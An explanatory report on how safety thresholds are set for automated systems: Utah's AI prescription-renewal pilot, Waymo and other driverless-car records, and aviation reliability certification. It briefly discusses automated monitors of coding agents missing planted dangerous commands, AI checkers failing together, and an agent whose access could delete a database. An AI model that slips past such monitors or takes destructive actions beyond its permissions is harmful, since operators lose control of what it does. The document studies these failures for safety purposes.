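*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes later figures that Doctronic reported to the state, covering January to September. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

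Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most about a quarter, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal during the first five months. The two figures probably count different things. Many patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list before the AI reached a recommendation. Whatever the reason, the pilot has produced much less evidence about the AI's decisions than you would expect from the total number of requests.

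If the 13 flagged cases were among those 600 or so renewals, both physicians objected to at least 2.2% of them. This is consistent with the 3% from the first five months. At a rate of 2.2%, 100,000 renewals would include more than 2,000 that two physicians would have questioned on safety grounds.

The state has published severity ratings only for cases earlier than these 13. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that disagreements up to then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. If these 13 were similar, the AI may be making many small mistakes and few grave ones. But with so few renewals, the most dangerous kinds of mistake might not have come up yet.

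Doctronic has also said that there were no adverse events. But in phase one a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so the record reflects the AI and physicians working together, and doesn't show what would have happened if the 13 disputed renewals had gone straight to the pharmacy. Even with physician review, having no adverse events in fewer than 600 renewals would be consistent with a true rate of 0.5% or more. The company only has to report harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may not think to tell the service that renewed the prescription.

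Until recently, most of these figures relied on the company's own physicians. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state, according to Nonalgorithmic.

### Still in phase one at seven months

Physicians were approving every renewal in Utah's AI prescription pilot in January, although Fortune (2026) reported that month that an AI was prescribing medicine there with no doctor required. They were still doing so in July, when *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in phase one seven months after it began.

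That is the latest clear confirmation of the pilot's phase, and the September figures do not show whether it has since moved to a later one. Most likely, Utah has tested the AI as an assistant for most of 2026 and has not yet produced public evidence about how it performs alone.

Utah has also widened its use of AI in medicine. In October it authorised a system that can issue first-time prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, because no clinician has yet judged the medicine suitable for that patient. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) describes a wider group of pilots that also includes physical therapy after childbirth.

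### The medical board asks for a halt

The state's medical board learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The signatories argued that each renewal is a clinical decision in which someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

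The licensing division and the AI office refused the next day. They replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a physician was approving every renewal. That is a good response to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but the board was mainly worried about renewals without a physician, and physicians will stop approving every renewal as soon as phase two begins.

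Events partly supported the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it. Outside experts had removed several risky medicines from the list before launch, but flecainide stayed on it. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide. It also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

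These proposals distinguish medicines by how much harm a mistake could do, which the agreement's pooled count of 250 patients does not. They also weaken the office's argument in the memorandum that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, because they include laboratory checks for several drugs on the list.

### How carefully doctors renew prescriptions now

The office's best argument is that the AI should be compared with ordinary renewals, which often get little attention. In many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients they have never met. Utah also lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

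Without the pilot, some patients might get no renewal. The memorandum cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, also describes the pilot as a response to provider shortages and cost, and its safeguards as meaningful.

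The same kind of comparison helped justify IDx-DR, which misses some disease but reaches patients who would not otherwise have an eye examination. The case for IDx-DR was much stronger because researchers had measured both how many patients skip the examination and how much disease doctors miss. According to the Utah memorandum, there is little precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. The state acknowledged in its early status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

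The size of those benefits affects how much evidence of safety the state needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the service's users would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and that 2% of those would have been seriously harmed. The service would then prevent two serious harms per 1,000 users. After 1,250 clean reviews, the AI's rate of serious errors could still be 2.4 per 1,000 renewals, but not every serious error injures someone, so the service might well do more good than harm. If only 1% of users would have gone without, the benefit would be a tenth as large, and the state would need far more evidence to justify letting the AI act alone.

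Renewals by doctors also have a safety advantage that average error rates don't show. Because hundreds of doctors make different mistakes, their errors are unlikely to affect every patient who takes a particular drug, as a fault in the software could.

### Data the system does not see

In August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the public documents do not show that Doctronic's AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Nonalgorithmic's own examples are levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure medicine. Both are on Utah's list and require blood tests for safe use.

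The AI asks patients about these tests and has escalated cases that needed new ones. But a patient who remembers having a blood test may not know that it showed failing kidneys. The patient's answer would then seem reassuring, and the AI would have no reason to escalate. The Danish eye-screening software had a similar problem with unreadable images.

The state accepts much of this argument. Its memorandum lists information missing from pharmacy records, including blood pressure trends, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The state also accepts that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are what the pilot treats.

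Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment, but not require either. It reasoned that a strict requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor, and that the riskiest medicines were already off the list. Patients without a regular doctor are among those who could benefit most from the service, but they are also the least likely to have recent test results. Access to their records would not solve that problem, because some of them need a new blood test before a human or an AI can safely renew medicines such as sacubitril-valsartan.

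### Who answers for a wrong renewal

According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and the company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. But when the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, they denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

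At $4 a renewal, six months of fees would usually come to less than $200, so a patient who had a serious bleed could recover almost nothing in damages if a court enforced that limit.

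## Driverless cars and the human benchmark

A physician in Utah can take a minute to review a prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but a car has to steer and brake continuously, so nobody can approve each action first. Companies that test driverless cars have instead put safety drivers behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software makes a mistake. This is already autonomous use by the definitions used for AI agents, because the car acts without waiting for approval and the safety driver can only interrupt it.

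### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software and the safety driver were doing in the last few seconds before the crash.

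The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it treated her as a new object with no history, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at that point before braking hard, to allow for a false alarm and to give the safety driver time to take over.

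The safety driver was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

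The safety driver had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when it rarely fails. Baggage screeners and radiologists have the same difficulty with rare targets, but a safety driver has only a few seconds to notice a failure.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Its cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

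Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar could interfere with Uber's radar. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system working. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that ordinary automatic braking would have protected her better than the driver Uber relied on. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking on, put two people in each car and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away.

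### Miles without a death

Once a company removes the safety driver, the case for the car depends on its own record. Two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out in 2016 how long that record would have to be. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of death-free miles needed is

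n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With a confidence level of C = 0.95 and a per-mile reliability of R = 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million miles without a death. This is an instance of the rule of three used in drug trials, because n is almost exactly 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A record with no failures is also the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed to answer harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

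| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

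In the last row, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could show by test driving alone, before putting its cars on sale, that they cause fewer deaths. They recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They also warned that the death rate for human drivers changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024. Using the 2024 rate would lower the 275 million miles to 250 million.

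### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's safety data. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

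Waymo compares its taxis with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare. It takes the human crash rates from police records, gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

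| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
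| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The 95% figure is based on only three crashes. If the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction in serious crashes could be from about 85% to 99%. The injury figures are more precise because they include many more crashes. The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

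These totals combine every version of the software since 2020. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few to compare. The record is therefore strong evidence about how Waymo has developed and run its cars, but much weaker evidence about a newly installed version. Waymo uses separate tests before release to decide whether a new version is ready.

### The insurers' study

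The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked part of this record independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four urban areas. They got Waymo's mileage from the company because no law requires operators to report it.

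During those years, federal rules made companies report even a scraped bumper, while human drivers often didn't report such minor damage. The three researchers therefore read descriptions of the crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes Waymo's record look worse, and ended up with 64 crashes.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
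|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Overall, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 60% to 75% below the human rate. The Austin result depends on two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% higher. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven about 38 times as far in Austin, and its own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the early result gives little reason to think its cars drive worse in that city.

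The San Francisco result is more puzzling. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the small difference may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are worth reporting. Another likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, as the comparison area, while Waymo's taxis mostly drove in the dense city.

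The choice of human benchmark can greatly change the result. The IIHS study puts the human rate of injury crashes around San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71 for the streets its taxis use. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the higher number but only 47% below the lower one. The comparison with the lower number is too harsh on Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that are never reported to the police. Waymo does better than human drivers by either measure, but how much better is much less certain.

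Some of the smaller findings are also uncertain. In the study, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more common for Waymo, but that figure is based on three crashes, and Waymo's longer record shows a large reduction.

About half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This explains part of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it, because crashes that set off an airbag fell just as much, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

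### Whether deaths can be compared

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts in the comparison because human death rates also include crashes involving blameless drivers. The same method requires about 435 million miles with one death on the record and about 578 million with two.

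The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. It covers all roads and counts each death once, while studies of driverless cars count every vehicle in a fatal crash. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove in the study. Waymo's cars were in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of also having none.

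Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet that had one fatal crash over that distance could claim with 95% confidence to be safer than human drivers, but a fleet that had two narrowly could not. A single crash can therefore change the result, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. It has already published the human death rates it plans to use, which should make it harder to choose a more flattering comparison later.

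For now, data on serious injuries provide the best evidence about deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only the kinds of crashes that already kill people, and software could also fail in ways that no human driver would.

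### Harms that a crash rate hides

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had reported a good average safety record before the crash that ended its driverless service. In April 2023 it announced that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

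The software had mistaken the crash for a side collision. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. IDx-DR has a much safer fallback, since a patient referred by mistake loses only some time. Few people would drive on after hitting a pedestrian they had seen in front of them, but the crash would appear in a table of crash rates as just one more with a serious injury.

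Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month, and the federal road safety regulator later penalised it for not fully reporting the crash. Teoh and colleagues give no crash rate for Cruise because, unlike Waymo, it did not publish the mileage they needed.

Waymo's cars have also failed to stop for school buses. Drivers must stop when a bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be about to cross. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and entering active crime scenes. Austin's school district counted at least 19 illegal passes by late November 2025, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December.

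None of those passes injured a child, so the crash rates don't include them, but they are still useful evidence about the tail. Illegal passes happen much more often than injuries, so an operator that counts the passes can find the fault before anyone gets hurt. For the same reason, the Princeton researchers record the rules an agent breaks as well as the tasks it fails.

### A thousand cars on the same day

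On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without trouble, but so many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind, leaving cars waiting in the road.

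This is a correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail together because they share a fault or depend on the same thing. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, about one car breaks down each day. If the only fault stops every car at once, the whole fleet breaks down on one day in 1,000, on average, and no cars break down on the other days.

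| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakdowns per day | 1 | 1 |
| Share of days with no breakdowns | 37% | 99.9% |
| Most breakdowns to expect on any day in three years | 5 or 6 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a whole year without a breakdown | Practically zero | 69% |

These two fleets have the same average. But a recovery crew that can move ten cars a day could keep up with the independent faults almost indefinitely, and would need 100 days to clear the streets after the shared fault. The difference matters because the harm from each breakdown depends on how many other cars have stalled. One stalled car is a nuisance, but hundreds can stop fire engines from getting through.

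The last row of the table matters most to anyone who judges a fleet by its record. With the shared fault, the fleet has a 69% chance of completing its first year, or 365,000 car-days, without a breakdown. Someone who treated those car-days as independent trials would conclude from the rule of three that a car breaks down on fewer than one day in 120,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000. The year contains 365 trials of the shared fault, so a year without breakdowns shows only that the fault occurs on fewer than about one day in 120.

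The power cut also exposed a weakness in relying on people to help cars remotely. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, that every answer takes a minute, and that 25 people are on duty. On average only 17 are busy, so they can keep up. If the traffic lights fail and all 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, the last car waits 40 minutes. A company that measured how often its cars asked for help, and how quickly they got it on an ordinary day, would have no warning of this.

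Operators can contain some shared faults by installing an update on a few cars first. This doesn't protect against outside triggers, such as a power cut or the flash floods that stranded Waymos in Atlanta in 2026. For those, an operator needs spare staff, cars that can get out of the way without help, or an agreed point at which it takes its cars off the streets. Bad weather and power cuts also affect many human drivers at once, but drivers respond differently, so some keep moving.

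Waymo's comparison with human drivers mostly leaves out stalled cars, because Waymo counts a stopped car only if another vehicle hits it. A car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes therefore doesn't add to the crash rate, even if the patient dies.

### Average drivers and careful drivers

Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless car "safe", because the human rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. They think it is equally legitimate to ask how well a human could drive. Streetsblog, in its headline, calls the human standard "way too low".

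According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If drunk drivers cover very few of the miles, and deaths fall in proportion when those crashes are removed, the rate for sober drivers is about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for all drivers. A car that was 20% safer than the average driver would have a rate of 0.87, about a third higher than that of sober drivers. This is a rough estimate, because alcohol does not cause every crash it is involved in. But it shows how a car could be safer than the average driver and still be a bad choice for a careful person.

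Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

Waymo defends comparing its cars with the average driver on the grounds that this shows how they change the safety of today's roads. That comparison is the right one for a city that wants fewer injuries, as long as the taxis replace typical driving. The benefit is larger than the comparison shows if they mostly carry people who would otherwise have driven home drunk, and smaller if they mostly replace sober taxi drivers. Waymo has found no public data that would let it compare its cars with human taxi drivers.

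The careful driver is a better benchmark for someone deciding whether to let a car drive itself, but much harder to measure. Police records show how many crashes involve alcohol, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Before releasing software, Waymo tests it in simulated emergencies against a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. Regulators could set a similar test, though they would have to decide how quickly a careful driver reacts and which emergencies to include.

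The choice of benchmark would be decisive for a company whose cars were only slightly better than average, but it matters less with a lead as large as Waymo's. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's 82% reduction would still be 64% when measured against them. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, a tougher benchmark because those cars have better safety features.

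### New kinds of harm

Some people object to driverless cars, even if the cars reduce injuries overall, because they also cause harms that a competent driver would not. Thoma's argument about designers is a strong reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and that driverless cars would kill 40, including 5 in ways that no human driver would. A rule against any new kind of harm would keep the cars off the road, and 60 more people would die each year.

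The objection is stronger when the people at risk change. If the five were children crossing in front of school buses, their parents could fairly complain that their children had become less safe so that others could be safer. The total of 40 does not show who bears the risk. A new kind of harm may also be the first sign of a fault that every car shares, in which case five deaths in one year could become many more when the fleet grows or conditions change.

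A regulator can usually restrict driverless cars instead of either accepting a new harm or banning them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, until it had fixed the fault. Waymo declined. The restriction would have removed most of the danger and let the service run for the rest of the day. The drawback would have been the crashes that the taxis would have prevented in those hours, which someone could estimate from Waymo's own figures. Drug regulators make a similar choice when they restrict who may receive a medicine instead of withdrawing it.

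### The cost of waiting

Kalra later worked with another RAND researcher, David Groves, on the opposite danger, that regulators would wait too long. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model of American road deaths up to 2070, which they ran for 500 futures, and compares two of those futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
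| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Reach about 90% better | By 2035 | Before release |
| Make up 80% of miles driven | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in most of them it also saved more in the short run. Cars that are only slightly better than human drivers save few lives at first. But they start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner, and under the model's assumptions they improve faster because they drive more miles. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time, and said he had no influence on the work.

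That assumption about learning may not hold. If a company can learn almost as much from simulation and from cars with safety drivers, it can improve its cars without releasing them early, and fewer people die because of the delay. Testing with safety drivers also has risks, as the Tempe crash showed, but a few hundred test cars endanger far fewer people than cars on general sale.

Kalra also acknowledged that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and cost more lives than a delay would. She thought the right time to deploy was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were each enough to shut down a driverless programme. Waymo kept growing after both, so the backlash has so far fallen mainly on the companies responsible. That might not hold if a fault injured people in many cities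 on the same day.

The most serious difficulty with early release is knowing that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. By the method Kalra herself used in earlier work with Paddock, a company would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths, more than 180 times as far as Waymo has driven. If a regulator released cars that seemed 10% safer but were really 10% more dangerous, more people would die until someone noticed. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

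Defenders of early release can answer that injuries and crashes provide evidence much sooner than deaths, and that a gradual release limits the harm if the cars prove less safe than expected. Waymo's growth supports them. According to Teoh and colleagues, its cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. At the average human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over either distance, so even a car twice as dangerous would probably have killed nobody in 2020. A regulator can therefore let a small fleet start on modest evidence and require more as the fleet grows, as long as the regulator also watches for shared faults that a small fleet may never reveal.

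## How deployment thresholds are set

Waymo decides when a new version of its software is ready for the road, while a drug company needs FDA approval. The cases so far also differ in what people measured before approving a product and what they compared it with.

| Case | Measure | Benchmark | Evidence | Who decides | Main limits on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Average benefit, adverse events | Benefits outweigh risks for the stated use | About 1,500 people for a typical long-term medicine | FDA | Prescribing doctor, warnings, restricted supply |
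| AI agents under test | Tasks completed, consistency, broken rules | 99.9% to 99.999%, a suggestion by researchers | Up to five runs of 191 tasks | Each operator | None in the tests |
| Coding agents | Share of dangerous commands stopped | None | 1,053 planted commands | The company using the agent | Narrow permissions, undo, separate backups |
| IDx-DR | Sensitivity and specificity | 85% and 82.5%, fixed before the trial | 819 patients | FDA | Referral, yearly repeat |
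| Utah renewals | Agreement with physicians | "Consistent safety", with no pass mark | 250 patients, then 1,000 | State officials | Excluded medicines, escalation |
| Waymo | Crashes and injuries per mile | Average human driver | 271.3 million miles | The company, for each new version | Gradual growth, recalls, suspending the service |

Researchers fixed accuracy targets in advance only for IDx-DR, and a missed case of moderate disease counts the same under those targets as one that threatens the patient's sight. Aircraft regulators set a separate limit for each kind of failure, but none of these thresholds does.

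### A limit for each level of severity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their effects and sets lower limits on how often the worse ones may occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
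| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure. A manufacturer normally can't meet this requirement by showing that the fault is very unlikely.

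The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing up a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim was less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system at this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They thought the target was reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems.

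An airline could write a similar rule for a booking agent. It might tolerate a wrong seat on one booking in 100 and a wrong refund on one in 10,000, and require that no single error can delete the bookings database. The last condition, which PocketOS would have failed, is the easiest to check because an engineer can look up what the agent has access to without running tests.

### Three billion hours without a failure

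By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per billion hours. Running 1,000 copies around the clock would cut this to about 340 years, provided the software stayed the same throughout.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used an even stricter example, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that reliable would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

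Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. Suppose that someone with no earlier information about a program has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours without one, but only a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the next billion. To be more confident, the observer needs good reasons to trust the program before the test begins.

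Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less over time, because the common faults show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of these barely improves the system, and the fix may introduce a worse fault.

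Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. But the assumption of independence needs evidence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely even if the teams never communicated.

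Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows the same pattern. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed if their errors had been independent of the check's, but they caught only 6. An operator who multiplied the two miss rates would overestimate the protection. The same caution applies when one AI checks another, since agents built on the same model often fail together, according to Pan and colleagues.

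Testing faster than real time is more promising for some AI systems than for flight control software. A flight control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so simulating it at normal speed saves no time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, instead of more than a million, if a computer could test ten inputs a second. An AI that makes one important decision a day could benefit from this, but a service that makes millions could not, because it needs a far lower error rate per decision to achieve the same error rate per hour.

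Someone also has to know the right answer to every test case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument 18 years later and acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that marked the answers was correct. The errors in τ-bench's answer keys illustrate the second problem.

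### What certification relies on instead

For aircraft hardware, engineers can calculate a very small probability from larger ones that they can measure. Suppose a component fails once in a million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed. The chance of losing both in a given hour is then one in a billion. Showing that a component meets the one-in-a-million figure takes about 3 million hours of testing, which 1,000 copies could complete in about four months. The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent, so manufacturers also have to look for shared causes, such as a common power supply.

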